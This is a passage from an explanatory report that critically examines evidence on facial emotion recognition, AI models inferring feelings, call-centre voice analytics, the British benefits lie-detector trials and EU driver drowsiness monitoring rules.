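The actors' faces might have looked more consistent if the scenes had been sorted differently, rather than by emotion words. To test this, the researchers had an algorithm group the scenes by their ratings, choosing the grouping that made the faces within each group most alike. Of the 80 groups it produced, 34 had moderately consistent faces, but only one of these resembled the textbook face for a single emotion, fear. This doesn't establish that actors follow some other set of rules, because most of the groups with the most similar faces contained only two to four photographs.

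Other participants rated the actors' faces, either alone or together with the scene. Ratings of the face and scene together correlated at 0.84 with ratings of the scene alone, and at 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. Anger was the only emotion for which the face mattered more than the scene. So when people seem to read a face correctly in daily life, they are probably getting much of their information from the situation.

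### The case for shared expressions

According to basic emotion theory, certain emotions evolved with characteristic facial signals that people everywhere produce and recognise. The classic evidence comes from Papua New Guinea, where Ekman asked members of a preliterate community to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. American viewers recognised the expressions with high accuracy, according to the review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, and people in Papua New Guinea recognised posed American faces.

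In one such test, described by Barrett and colleagues, 34 American students watched videos of nine people and chose from six emotion words. They picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust. Their results for surprise (27%) and fear (18%) were not reliably better than guessing, which would give about 17%. This is good evidence that people on opposite sides of the world share some ideas about how a happy or sad face looks, but the expressions in the videos were posed. More recent work in small-scale societies has found less support for universal emotion perception. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of it in a community of hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania.

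The theory treats the textbook face as a prototype with variations and expects people to exaggerate or suppress expressions according to local "display rules", so it doesn't require every angry person to scowl. An employee who is angry with a manager may keep a straight face because a scowl is so easy to recognise. This explanation is reasonable, but it needs separate evidence of suppression. Without that evidence, a defender of the theory could explain any missing scowl by saying the person suppressed it.

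Cowen, the Berkeley psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues provide some of that evidence in a much larger study. People in North America, Europe, Japan and elsewhere filmed themselves with webcams as they watched short videos of subjects such as births, funerals, practical jokes and landscapes, then reported what they had felt by choosing from 34 emotions. This produced 45,231 recordings of reactions to 2,185 videos.

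English-speaking and Japanese participants reported at least 21 kinds of feeling in common, and their facial expressions distinguished at least 12. That is more than the six basic emotions, but, surprisingly, the expressions did not separate sadness from anger, or joy from relief.

Facial expressions predicted feelings better when the researchers averaged them over many people. Predictions from one American's recording had a correlation of 0.26 with how the average American felt about the same video. In Japan the correlation was 0.14. When the researchers used the average expression of many viewers, the estimated correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80.

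Averaging works because individual reactions are noisy. One American recording captured only 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American expression. If individual quirks are independent, the share that *N* recordings capture is:

share = 0.145*N* ÷ (0.855 + 0.145*N*)

Ten recordings would capture about 63%, and fifty about 89%. A film studio could therefore learn a lot about a trailer from the faces of a test audience. But the software predicts how the average viewer feels, so the high correlations don't show that it can tell how any one viewer feels.

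The comparison between countries supports the idea of display rules. A model trained on American faces could not predict Japanese participants' feelings, with a correlation of 0.01. After the researchers adjusted for how intensely people in each country moved their faces, the correlation rose to 0.67. The Japanese participants, of whom there were only 61, seem to have made many of the same movements more faintly. This is good evidence of shared patterns, but it also means that an American classifier sold in Japan could produce nearly worthless scores unless the company recalibrated it first.

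Two features of the study probably made faces seem more revealing than they usually are. The instructions told participants to use their faces expressively, because some people in pilot versions said they had held back their reactions. Participants also knew they were recording themselves, so some may have made the face they thought a video called for. An employee or pupil under observation may have reasons to hide their reactions instead. The lead researchers also work at Hume AI, a company that builds emotion-aware AI, although they openly acknowledge in the paper how little a single recording reveals.

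### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that facial movements accompany emotions more often than they would by chance, and that the two don't correspond one to one. Cowen and colleagues write that their findings don't support versions of basic emotion theory in which a facial movement is diagnostic of an emotional state. Barrett and colleagues say that facial movements do carry meaning, but that it depends on context much more than most people assume.

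Researchers disagree about why expressions of the same emotion vary. Defenders of basic emotion theory, and Cowen and colleagues with their broader set of emotions, see common patterns that culture and personality strengthen or weaken. Barrett favours the theory of constructed emotion, in which people build each instance of anger from the situation and from concepts they have learned, so there is no core expression to modify. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) argue in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* that the two sides are partly answering different questions, since basic emotion theories focus on how emotions evolved and constructed emotion theory focuses on what causes them in the moment.

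Whichever side of this dispute is right, a product that scores one person at one moment needs more than a picture of the face. It also needs information about the person's habits if culture and personality adjust a common pattern, or about the situation if people construct expressions from it. The dispute matters more for whether better data could fix the problem, because stable patterns would be easier to learn.

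### Do newer models infer what people feel?

Current AI models can process the whole scene, and they are good at describing how people look. *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's ratings of 138 social features in images and clips from films resembled those of 2,254 people. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* reports that GPT-4o named the intended emotion 86% of the time on a standard set of posed faces. Models also do well on general questions about emotions. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) found that six models averaged 81% on emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56% for people.

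None of these tests included asking a real person what they were feeling. Even matching observers' judgments is harder outside films and posed photographs. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), models rated the sentiment of parliamentary speeches and matched human ratings less closely when working from video than from transcripts.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smile on the Face, Sadness in the Eyes*, compared felt and visible emotion directly. They showed emotional video clips to 121 people, filmed their faces and tracked their eyes. Each of the 1,303 recordings got one label for the emotion felt, based on the viewer's self-rating and the emotion the clip was meant to produce, and another for the expression on the face. The researchers trained models to predict each label from seven options:

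| | Visible expression | Felt emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Face only, overall accuracy | 47% | 30% |
| Face only, average across the seven options | 27% | 26% |
| Face and eyes, overall accuracy | 51% | 34% |
| Face and eyes, average across the seven options | 33% | 28% |

When every emotion counts equally, the face-only model is only slightly better at reading expressions than feelings. Its overall accuracy is much higher for expressions, but "neutral" was by far the most common expression label, so a model could score well by choosing it often. The model was poor at both tasks, and many people felt something while their faces showed nothing that the labellers could name. Adding eye tracking improved the results for felt emotion by only a few percentage points. The expression labels are also imperfect, because the researchers used software to suggest them and kept any suggestion that matched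 the felt emotion.

The same gap appears in text and speech. In customer service messages, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found agreement of only 0.21 between writers' own emotion labels and other people's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) found that models of speech and text trained on observers' labels did worse at predicting self-reports. However, the models did well at judging how positive or negative speakers felt when the content seemed to matter a lot to the speaker. The subject a person is talking about may sometimes reveal more about their feelings than their appearance or voice.

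Context could help with faces too, since it might distinguish an angry scowl from a thoughtful one. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) tested this on video of people taking objects from a robot. Gemini 2.5 Flash described their emotions in a sentence or two, and the researchers used a language model to score how close each description was in meaning to those of human observers. Gemini averaged 0.860, while an older system that combined a face classifier with an object detector averaged 0.771.

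In a second experiment, 40 people assembled bags of sweets with a robot that made a deliberate mistake. This time the researchers compared Gemini's descriptions with what the participants said they felt, and the average score fell to 0.693. The drop suggests that Gemini detects what an observer would see but misses some of what the person feels. It doesn't measure the size of that gap, because the tasks differed and the prompt was about the emotions the person was "expressing". Poor answers can also score high on this scale. The older system scored 0.771 with answers like "neutral person, scissors, chair", so a score of 0.693 is far from 69% accuracy.

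Context seems to have mainly helped Gemini describe the scene as an observer would. When it had to answer in the older system's format, with one emotion word and a list of objects, its emotion words were only slightly closer to the observers' descriptions (0.808 against 0.799), a difference that could easily be chance. Newer models may infer more from the same video, and a system that knew someone's history might do better still. *OSMO* (2026) moves in that direction, using voice, gaze and surroundings to try to track the emotions of people wearing smart glasses. But if someone hides their irritation well, the video may contain no sign of it for a better model to detect.

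After its mistake, the robot gave either a fixed apology or one that Gemini had adapted to the emotion it detected, and 31 of the 40 participants still preferred the adapted version. Yet Gemini's descriptions matched the feelings of those 31 people hardly better than those of the other nine (0.697 against 0.678), and the adapted apology didn't restore trust in the robot. Some participants called the adapted apology "sincere", and it may have pleased people mostly because it sounded attentive, whether or not Gemini had identified their emotions correctly.

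## What did call centres learn from scoring voices?

Call centres seem like a good place to measure emotion, even though there are no faces to read. They already record their calls, their agents wear headsets, and software can compare a caller's voice with how it sounded a minute earlier. Companies have used voice analysis to coach agents and to try to catch liars. There is much better evidence on how well the second use works, because the British government tried it on thousands of real callers and then checked many of their claims.

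### From sound to score

The software cuts the audio into short slices and measures the pitch and energy of each. Pitch depends on how fast the speaker's vocal folds vibrate, and energy is roughly how loud the voice is. Over longer stretches, the software also estimates speaking rate, the length of pauses and how often two people talk at once. A classifier then turns these measurements into a label or a score. As with faces, developers usually train it on recordings that people have labelled. The agent may then get a prompt to slow down, or a supervisor may get a list of calls worth hearing.

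Some of the measurements describe behaviour that anyone can check. If the software reports that an agent interrupted a caller six times, a supervisor can play the recording and count. People may disagree about whether "mm-hm" is an interruption, but they can agree on a rule. Nobody can count annoyance this way. MIT News' *Watch your tone*, an article about the voice-analytics company Cogito, explains that fast speech or interruptions may indicate annoyance, and that an unusual series of long pauses may indicate disapproval or confusion. These are reverse inferences, and the behaviour can easily have other causes. A caller may talk fast because her lunch break is nearly over, or go quiet while she looks for her policy number.

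People in the industry have known about this problem since at least 2010, when a panel of experts discussed it in Call Centre Helper's *Does Emotion Detection Really Exist?*. One contributor wrote that software correctly classified fewer than 60% of clips even when the recordings were noise-free and each expressed a single emotion. Real calls add background noise, compressed audio and callers who are grateful and irritated at once. Another contributor pointed out that some people shout when angry and others go quiet, and that the shouters may also shout when happy. A third had heard that companies advertised the feature anyway because "everyone else says they can do it, so we have to say we can".

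Classifiers have since become better at classifying labelled clips, but how callers sound to a listener can still differ from how they feel.

In the panel's best example of a useful score, a company had announced a price cut and was surprised by a large group of agitated calls about it. It looked into why, and found that many of the callers had recently signed fixed-price contracts and were upset at missing the lower price. The score didn't have to be right about each caller, because averaging over many calls smooths out individual quirks, much as it did for the film-watchers' faces. But averaging doesn't remove errors that affect a whole group. The panel suggested that callers from Scotland and north-east England might sound brusquer than equally annoyed callers from the south-west, so a company comparing its regional offices could mistake a way of speaking for bad service.

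### What Cogito's figures can show

Cogito grew out of the work of Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a professor at the MIT Media Lab. In 2001 Pentland sat through some awful board meetings in India and noticed that the trouble was how people spoke rather than what they said. Pentland and other researchers then built name badges with sensors that tracked people's movements and voices during conversations. According to MIT News, the researchers predicted the outcomes of job interviews, investment pitches and dates with 70% to 80% accuracy without knowing what anyone had said.

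This is a claim of criterion validity, meaning that the score predicts an outcome, and it is hard to judge without the base rates. A score can also predict the outcome without detecting an emotion. For example, a candidate may speak fluently in an interview because they know the subject.

Pentland and Joshua Feast, then a business student at MIT, launched Cogito in 2007. Its software later gave agents live prompts about their pace, their interruptions and their rapport with the caller. Cogito's *Real-Time Coaching and Guidance for Your Agents* describes a system that evaluates more than 200 acoustic signals and builds on "hundreds of millions of analyzed phone calls". The system gives supervisors a score for the customer's experience and another for the employee's, which they can use to check on staff well-being during a shift.

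If listeners supply the labels, more calls only help the software predict listeners' judgments, so the number of calls is less impressive than it sounds. Sounding pleasant is also part of an agent's job, so an agent who has learned to keep an even pace and a warm tone could get a good employee well-being score on a terrible day.

Cogito's main evidence in the MIT News article is a case study at a large health insurer, where agents using the software spoke with 300,000 members. Enrolment in the insurer's services rose by 4%, calls became 23% shorter and customer engagement rose by 25%.

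These results are little evidence of whether the software judged anyone's emotions correctly, though a buyer might reasonably care more about the results than about the psychology. The article mentions no comparison group of agents working without the software, so the results could also owe something to new training, a change in the mix of callers, or agents changing their behaviour because they were monitored.

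Call times may have fallen because agents ended calls with uninterested members sooner, not because customers were happier. Before the change, agents had been spending too much time on these members. Suppose every call lasted 10 minutes and 40 in every 100 were with uninterested members. If agents learned to end those 40 calls after 4 minutes, the average would fall to 7.6 minutes, a drop of 24%, without any change in the other 60 calls.

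The 25% rise in engagement may be circular evidence, because Cogito's software estimates engagement from the voice and MIT News doesn't say whether the figure came from that estimate. If it did, agents could have raised the score by pausing more and letting callers talk, even if callers were bored, because the score partly reflects turn-taking. Enrolment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the software, but it rose the least.

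Even if the prompts caused all three changes, the benefit may have come from counting behaviour such as talking time rather than from scoring emotion. The insurer's members had found agents too dominating, and showing agents how much of the call they had spent talking might have fixed that. The insurer could have tested this by giving some agents prompts based only on countable behaviour and others the full system. If both groups did equally well, the emotion scores would have added nothing. Checking the scores' accuracy would take a different test, such as comparing them with how callers said they had felt, straight after calls in which the agent saw no prompts.

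Despite all this, the product has stayed on the market. The American software company Verint completed its purchase of Cogito on 11 October 2024 for $38.2 million, plus up to $23.2 million if certain conditions were met (Call Centre Helper, *Verint Has Acquired Cognito to Advance AI-Driven CX*). By December, Verint had used the technology to build a bot that scores every call in a contact centre as it happens (Mitchell, 2024, *Verint Acquires Cogito, Develops a Bot That Scores Live Customer Conversations*). The investment firm Thoma Bravo then agreed to buy Verint in a deal that valued the company at $2 billion (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025, *Kirkland Advises Thoma Bravo on Agreement to Acquire Verint for $2 Billion*).

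The evidence in the marketing has hardly changed. Verint advertises a telecoms company whose calls became 30 seconds shorter and a health plan whose net promoter score rose by 16%. That score is the percentage of customers who would warmly recommend a company minus the percentage who would not, so a 16% rise could mean a move from 50 to 58 or from 10 to 11.6. The score does at least come from customers' own answers, but Verint credits the rise to "interventions" that followed its measurements, and good interventions can help even when the measurements that prompted them are inaccurate.

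### Listening for lies

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had a more specific aim, to judge from the voice whether a person claiming benefits was telling the truth. It tested voice risk analysis, which used software from the Israeli company Nemesysco. The outsourcing firm Capita held the licence to use the software in the British public sector. Trials began in the London borough of Harrow in May 2007 and grew to include 24 councils, which mostly used the technique on people claiming help with rent or council tax.

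In the calls that Adams, Oldfield and colleagues (2010) studied in *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots*, the operator first asked for uncontroversial details, such as the caller's name and address, and the software used the answers to set a baseline for that person's voice. The operator then read from a script about income, savings and who lived in the household. When the software detected a supposed sign of untruthfulness, the operator saw a message flash on the screen and heard a beep, but had to continue with the script without challenging the answer.

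Operators also listened for "behaviours" such as evasive answers, suspicious pauses and nervous laughter. At the end they put the caller on hold and weighed the beeps, the behaviours and their own experience of benefit claims. They fast-tracked callers they judged low risk. A high-risk caller might face a second call, a request for documents or a formal interview.

A personal baseline accounts for people who always speak fast or at a high pitch. It doesn't help with people who are calm when giving an address but tense when talking about money, as many honest people are. Some potential claimants whom Adams and colleagues interviewed expected to be flagged because they were nervous. In STAMMA's *Worries over Voice Risk Analysis to combat crime*, an insurance broker who stammers raised a similar worry about callers who block on a word. The councils excluded some harder cases from the trials,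 including complicated claims and people who had reported a learning disability or mental health problem, so the results come from callers who should have been relatively easy to assess.

### Fifteen positive results out of 23

The DWP published its evaluation in November 2010. Ministry of Truth's *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities*, a post on a British blog that is fiercely critical of the technology, quotes the results and adds data that its author obtained through a freedom of information request. The evaluation sorted the councils' trials by the kind of claim:

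| Kind of claim | Councils | Strong positive | Weak positive | No positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of an existing claim | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Reported change of circumstances | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New claim | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 10 | 8 |

This record is better than the technology's reputation. If the procedure had been worthless and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about one of the 23 results would have been positive. Unless the bar for a "weak positive" was very low, operators in some councils were probably identifying incorrect claims more often than they would have by chance.

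The combined data seem to show the same pattern. Of the high-risk callers whose claims officials followed up, 51% had a problem with their claim, compared with about 22% of a random sample of low-risk callers. Taken at face value, a high-risk rating meant that a claim was more than twice as likely to have a problem. (Ministry of Truth calls its figures "sensitivity" and "specificity", but it describes the shares of flagged and cleared callers who were rated correctly.)

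The gap may not have been so large. In the second phase of the trials, officials fully investigated 1,634 high-risk callers but never followed up another 1,390. Staff told the blog's author that many of these were obviously genuine, such as elderly people on fixed incomes. If all 1,390 were genuine, and the 51% figure applies to the other 1,634, then about 28% of high-risk callers had a faulty claim, not much above the 22% among low-risk callers.

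Combining councils' results can also create a gap where none exists. Two councils might each assess 1,000 callers and flag people at random. In the first, 40% of claims are wrong and operators flag half the callers. In the second, 10% are wrong and operators flag a tenth.

| | Flagged | Wrong claims among flagged | Not flagged | Wrong claims among not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First council | 500 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
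| Second council | 100 | 10 | 900 | 90 |
| Combined | 600 | 210 (35%) | 1,400 | 290 (21%) |

The flags carry no information within either council, but they seem informative when the data are combined. Something similar could have happened in the real trials, because councils reviewing existing claims deliberately chose people whose circumstances were likely to have changed.

The results for separate councils avoid this problem, and they varied widely. In the best trial, more than 90% of the high-risk callers whom officials checked had a faulty claim, and in the worst only 10% to 15% did. Some of this variation must reflect how many claims were wrong to begin with, so it doesn't prove that the procedure worked better in one place than in another. But a council couldn't know in advance which result it would get. Azara Blog's *Government drops phone-based lie detection system in job centres*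 (2009) quotes a BBC report that in an earlier trial on jobseekers in Nottinghamshire, almost two thirds of the applicants initially rated high risk were genuine.

The procedure also missed most of the incorrect claims that officials later found. In Lambeth, officials confirmed 192 overpayments in the first phase, but operators had rated only 29 of those callers high risk. In Harrow, it was 16 of 90. A council that fast-tracked every caller not rated high risk would have paid the other incorrect claims without further checks.

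Even these figures use a poor reference label for lying, because officials checked whether a claim was correct, and people often get claims wrong by mistake. According to POST's *Detecting Deception* (2011), a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, deliberate fraud accounted for only about a third of the money that the government overpaid in benefits. A perfect lie detector would have missed most of the overpayments, because someone who has forgotten to report a pay rise isn't lying. About 1 in 19 of the high-risk callers officials investigated were receiving too little money.

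### The script, the operator and the beep

The trials could not show whether the software had contributed anything. The DWP's evaluators acknowledged that they had never explicitly considered whether the technology itself worked. To find out, they would have needed to compare the results with those of operators who had the same script and training but heard either no beeps or random ones.

Adams and colleagues asked the operators what had helped to identify ineligible claims. The operators ranked talking by phone first, the script second, the behaviours third and the beeps last. One operator in Coventry said that wind, a television, a child or a cough could trigger the software, and that it sometimes beeped at her own voice or when nobody was speaking. She said a random beep could still make her listen harder to the next answer, but half the time she was too busy wondering why it had beeped.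 An operator in Aberdeen said the beeping made it impossible to focus completely on what people were saying.

Operators also described the strain of listening so closely all day. Several compared themselves to robots or machines, and some thought the monotony would lead to mistakes. Most still liked the procedure, because a phone call could settle a claim that used to take weeks of letters. Aberdeen settled its fastest claim in 23 minutes, compared with six to eight weeks before. A council could get most of that benefit from a telephone and a good list of questions.

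The software performed badly when tested without the benefits script. POST reports that peer-reviewed studies found voice analysis no more accurate than chance. In Science News' *The Truth Hurts*, the researcher Harnsberger explains that a high detection rate can mislead, because someone who called every statement a lie would catch every lie but also mislabel every true statement. The two voice-based detectors in question labelled true statements as lies about as often as they caught real lies.

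Ministry of Truth's *Purnell’s Lie Detector* describes a study of prisoners, 15% of whom had lied about their recent drug use. Nemesysco's software caught only 20% of those who lied. Flagging one prisoner in five at random would catch the same share.

The design of the software may explain these failures. The phonetician Francisco Lacerda, who analysed Nemesysco's patent, concluded that the program throws away most of the information in the speech signal. According to Ministry of Truth's account of his analysis, it then does basic statistics on two arbitrarily defined kinds of irregularity created by digitising the sound. Nemesysco's chief executive, Amir Liberman, told Science News that the software does distinguish stress from lies, but that he could not disclose how.

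In a 2009 study at the University of Arizona, the software's built-in verdict performed at chance, but three of its underlying measurements differed significantly between lies and true statements. The voice may well carry some trace of lying, but researchers who already know which statements are lies can often find some combination of measurements that fits them. In a 2003 report for the US Department of Defense, researchers had done this with an earlier version of the software, and they warned that the fit was biased in the software's favour. Their best formula used eight of the nine measurements for scripted questioning and only four for more realistic questioning, which suggests that it was partly fitting noise. Such a formula needs to be tested on new recordings before anyone uses it on callers.

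### Why the department stopped and councils continued

The Department for Work and Pensions gave up on scoring callers' voices after spending £2.16 million on trials, according to The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*. In its response to *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011), the department said it could not conclude that the procedure "worked effectively and consistently in a benefits environment". The evaluators had also found it hard to monitor the procedure's success. To know whether it was still working, a council would have to keep investigating a sizeable sample of low-risk callers, and avoiding those investigations was one of the main reasons to buy it. POST adds that the department was planning to deal with claimants online, which made any telephone technology less attractive.

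The company told POST that the system works when users implement and manage it properly, and that inconsistent operation had affected some of the pilots. That could explain part of the variation between councils. But unless the company defines proper use beforehand, no disappointing trial could refute its claim.

The evaluation allowed for this defence by saying the procedure might still work in other settings. Some councils carried on using the software. Local Government Lawyer cites a Guardian report that 24 local authorities had used it or were considering it. Southwark, in south London, said the software had helped catch nearly 4,000 people wrongly claiming council tax discounts and had saved more than £1.4 million in four months.

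Savings figures like these deserve suspicion, given what happened in Harrow. In May 2008 the council claimed savings of £420,000, on the assumption that two groups of people would otherwise have cheated. One was 132 people who refused to complete the assessment. The other was 500 people who had honestly reported a change in their circumstances and whom the operators had rated low risk. By March 2009 the council was reporting savings of £110,000.

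Some of those 132 people may have been put off by the thought of a lie detector. Psychologists use the term "bogus pipeline effect" for people's tendency to answer more honestly when they believe a machine can expose them. The effect works only on people who know about the machine, but most of the claimants Adams and colleagues interviewed hadn't noticed that software was analysing their voices. The interviewees had all been rated low risk, though, so the callers who hung up may have been paying more attention.

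Several private insurers used voice analysis to look for fraudulent claims. Allianz examined it for motor insurance but decided that ordinary fraud detection was more cost-effective. It also worried that customers would feel they were automatically under suspicion.

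## Do driver monitoring systems detect inattention?

Carmakers have an advantage over schools and call centres in monitoring attention, because a driver's inattention can have visible effects, such as the car drifting out of its lane or hitting something. Sleepiness also causes physical signs that a camera can record, most obviously closed eyes. Driver monitoring should therefore work if any attention monitoring does. The European Union now requires it in new cars, vans, buses and lorries.

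Driver monitoring systems are best at detecting when a driver's eyes are closed or looking away from the road. They are weaker at detecting drowsiness before the eyes close, and no current rule requires them to detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

### What each signal tracks

The simplest proxy for attention is a hand on the steering wheel. Cars that steer under the driver's supervision often check for one by sensing touch or the small forces that hands exert. A hand on the wheel shows that someone is in a position to take over, but not where they are looking. Some drivers have also fooled force sensors by attaching a weight to the wheel, according to *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review by the research company TRL for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency.

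Older drowsiness detectors rely on how the car moves. Volvo introduced one in 2007 that used a forward-facing camera to track the car's position in its lane, and Mercedes-Benz followed in 2009 with one based on steering. Alert drivers constantly make tiny steering corrections, while drowsy drivers make fewer of these and more large, sudden ones, and their cars wander more within the lane. Crosswinds and rough roads can also disturb steering, so the Mercedes system takes them into account, along with dozens of other measurements.

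These signals are closely related to safety, since a car that keeps wandering is dangerous whether its driver is sleepy or careless. But they appear only after the driving has become worse, and they are of little use in towns, where drivers constantly turn the wheel for good reasons.

Eye closure is a more direct sign of sleepiness. The usual measure is PERCLOS, the share of time the eyes are mostly closed, which rises as people get sleepier. Systems also time single closures. The *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for European buyers, counts a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of at least three seconds as sleep. A car at 110 km/h travels about 90 metres in three seconds, so a system that detects only sleep may warn the driver too late.

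Eyelids also differ between people. Euro NCAP expects systems to work for drivers whose eyelids are 6 to 12 millimetres apart when their eyes are open. A driver at the top of that range with half-closed eyes has the same 6-millimetre gap as a driver at the bottom who is fully awake, so software that used the same threshold for everyone would misjudge at least one of them. Deans and colleagues describe an add-on device that, according to its product information, doesn't work for people with "white eyebrows" or with wrinkles around their eyebrows, which must rule out many older drivers.

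A driver can be wide awake and still be reading a text message, so newer systems also track the direction of the head and eyes. Head direction is easier to measure than eye direction, but a camera that tracks only the head can miss some glances. It can detect a driver who turns to look into the passenger footwell, but miss one who moves only their eyes to read a phone held low on the steering wheel. Euro NCAP calls the first an "owl" movement and the second a "lizard" movement.

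Gaze is the most direct of these signals, but in a car, as in a classroom, it doesn't reliably show whether someone is paying attention. Prendez and colleagues (2024) reviewed the technology for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The experts they interviewed said that gaze can't reveal mind-wandering, or a driver who looks at a hazard and fails to see it, as Deans and colleagues report. Gaze can also make an attentive driver seem inattentive, such as one who looks away from the road ahead to check a side street.

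The EU's separate rule on distraction covers only visual distraction, which avoids the harder problem. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who has looked down, such as at a phone, for three and a half seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels nearly 50 metres in that time. The rule has applied to all new vehicles since July 2026. To check compliance, a test driver looks at set points inside the car. This is a sensible way to test whether the camera measures gaze correctly, but it doesn't test whether the system can detect that a driver isn't thinking about the road.

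Euro NCAP has known about this gap since at least 2022, when its *Driver Status Monitoring Dossier Guidance* let manufacturers say, for information only, whether their systems detected "cognitive distraction". The 2026 protocol awards no points for detecting it, and Deans and colleagues report that Euro NCAP plans to include it between 2029 and 2032.

### When the car steers itself

A monitoring system can learn about the driver from steering only while the driver is steering. Many new cars can keep themselves in the middle of a motorway lane while the driver supervises. Software then makes the small steering corrections, and it makes them just as smoothly when the driver is asleep. Because the same steering is equally likely whether the driver is drowsy or alert, Bayes' rule implies that observing it should not change the estimated probability of drowsiness. A detector that still relied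 on steering could rate a sleeping driver as perfectly alert. Prendez and colleagues therefore judged steering unsuitable for monitoring drivers in these cars.

Automation makes this failure worse because it removes the evidence of inattention just when supervising gets duller. It can also make earlier validation results obsolete. A steering-based detector might pass every test in a car without lane-centring, then become useless when the manufacturer adds that feature, even if the detector's code stays the same.

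A United Nations regulation now requires cars that steer under a driver's supervision to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car must ask them to look back at the road and make the warning more intense after another three seconds.

In a few cars, the driver may legally stop watching the road. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for example, lets the driver shop online in slow motorway traffic but may prompt them to take over at any time. The monitor therefore has to estimate whether the driver is available to take over, and staring at a screen doesn't count against them. Under another UN regulation, the system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. Someone absorbed in a film also blinks and moves, so these signs show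 that the driver is awake but are weak evidence of how quickly they could understand the traffic around them.

### What the European drowsiness rule tests

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the requirements for drowsiness warnings. For vehicles that can go faster than 70 km/h, it has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Although the system's official name is "driver drowsiness and attention warning", the regulation's tests cover only drowsiness.

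The reference label is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The car must warn the driver at level 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") and may do so at level 7 ("sleepy, no effort to keep awake").

The manufacturer runs the validation tests itself, with at least 10 people, on the road or in a simulator. Once participants start to feel sleepy, they rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. The regulation recommends muting the system's warnings during the tests so that they don't wake people up before the next rating.

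Self-ratings are useful here because they come from the driver and don't depend on the steering or eyelids that the system measures. But sleepy people may judge themselves poorly, and being asked every five minutes may keep them awake. The regulation also requires manufacturers to discard some sequences of ratings. If a driver rates themselves 7, then 8, then 6, and the system gave no warning, the test doesn't count because the ratings are "likely unreliable". They may be, but a driver who dozes, drifts over a line and gets a fright could give the same ratings.

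Manufacturers can use other labels, including EEG, PERCLOS and video ratings by at least three sleep experts, if they show that these are equivalent to the KSS. PERCLOS would be a poor choice for testing a camera that measures eye closure, because the test would mostly compare two measures of eye closure. Bitner and colleagues made a similar comparison when they checked NeuroSky's attention score against the EEG it came from.

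The pass mark is low. The system must detect more than 40% of drowsy episodes on average, or the manufacturer must show statistically that it detects more than 20% for at least 95% of participants. For tests on an open road, the thresholds drop to 35% and 17.5%. The Commission says in a recital that it wanted "realistic and attainable" requirements, given that drowsiness is measured indirectly, that drowsy people differ from one another, and the "relative immaturity of existing technologies".

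With so few participants, a weak system could also pass by luck. Each person needs to contribute only one drowsy episode, so a manufacturer could pass a simulator test by detecting 5 out of 10. A system that detects only 30% of episodes on average would do at least that well about 15% of the time. On an open road, where 4 out of 10 would be enough, the same system would pass about 35% of the time.

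An independent testing organisation, called a technical service, then reviews the manufacturer's evidence and may examine the raw data. It also runs its own test, using a procedure the manufacturer proposes. The system passes as soon as it produces a warning, and the technical service may repeat a failed test up to twice.

The test excludes results from the system's learning phase, up to a limit of 30 minutes. UNECE's *EDR and Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) recording duration* summarises an on-road study of 24 professional truck drivers, 17 of whom reached KSS 8 at night, after an average of 56 minutes. A driver who sets off already exhausted could reach KSS 8 much sooner, before the period the test covers.

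### A timer could get the required score

The acceptance criteria put no limit on false alarms. The regulation defines false positives and true negatives, but the pass mark uses only sensitivity. Participants who never become drowsy don't count towards the result, however many warnings they receive.

Suppose a driver rates themselves 6, then 7 three times, then 8, at five-minute intervals. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it is at least 7, so a warning at any point in those 20 minutes would count. A timer that went off every 20 minutes would therefore be credited with detecting every such driver, and one that went off every 40 minutes would be credited with detecting half of them, which is still above the pass mark.

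No authority would approve a timer. The regulation also says that systems must "avoid or minimise" errors and that validation must be scientifically sound, and manufacturers have to show how the behaviour they measure relates to drowsiness. These requirements give a careful examiner grounds to reject a system that warns constantly. But they set no numerical limit, so two examiners could reach different conclusions, and a buyer can't tell from a car's approval how often it will interrupt an alert driver.

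False alarms are hard to avoid because drivers are alert most of the time. Suppose a system checks once a minute whether the driver is drowsy and correctly classifies alert drivers 99% of the time (a specificity of 99%). It will produce 0.6 false alarms per hour of alert driving (60 × 0.01), or about 18 a month for someone who drives an hour a day. With the same specificity but a separate check every second, it would produce 36 an hour. Specificity therefore can't be converted into a false alarm rate unless the manufacturer also reports how often the system checks.

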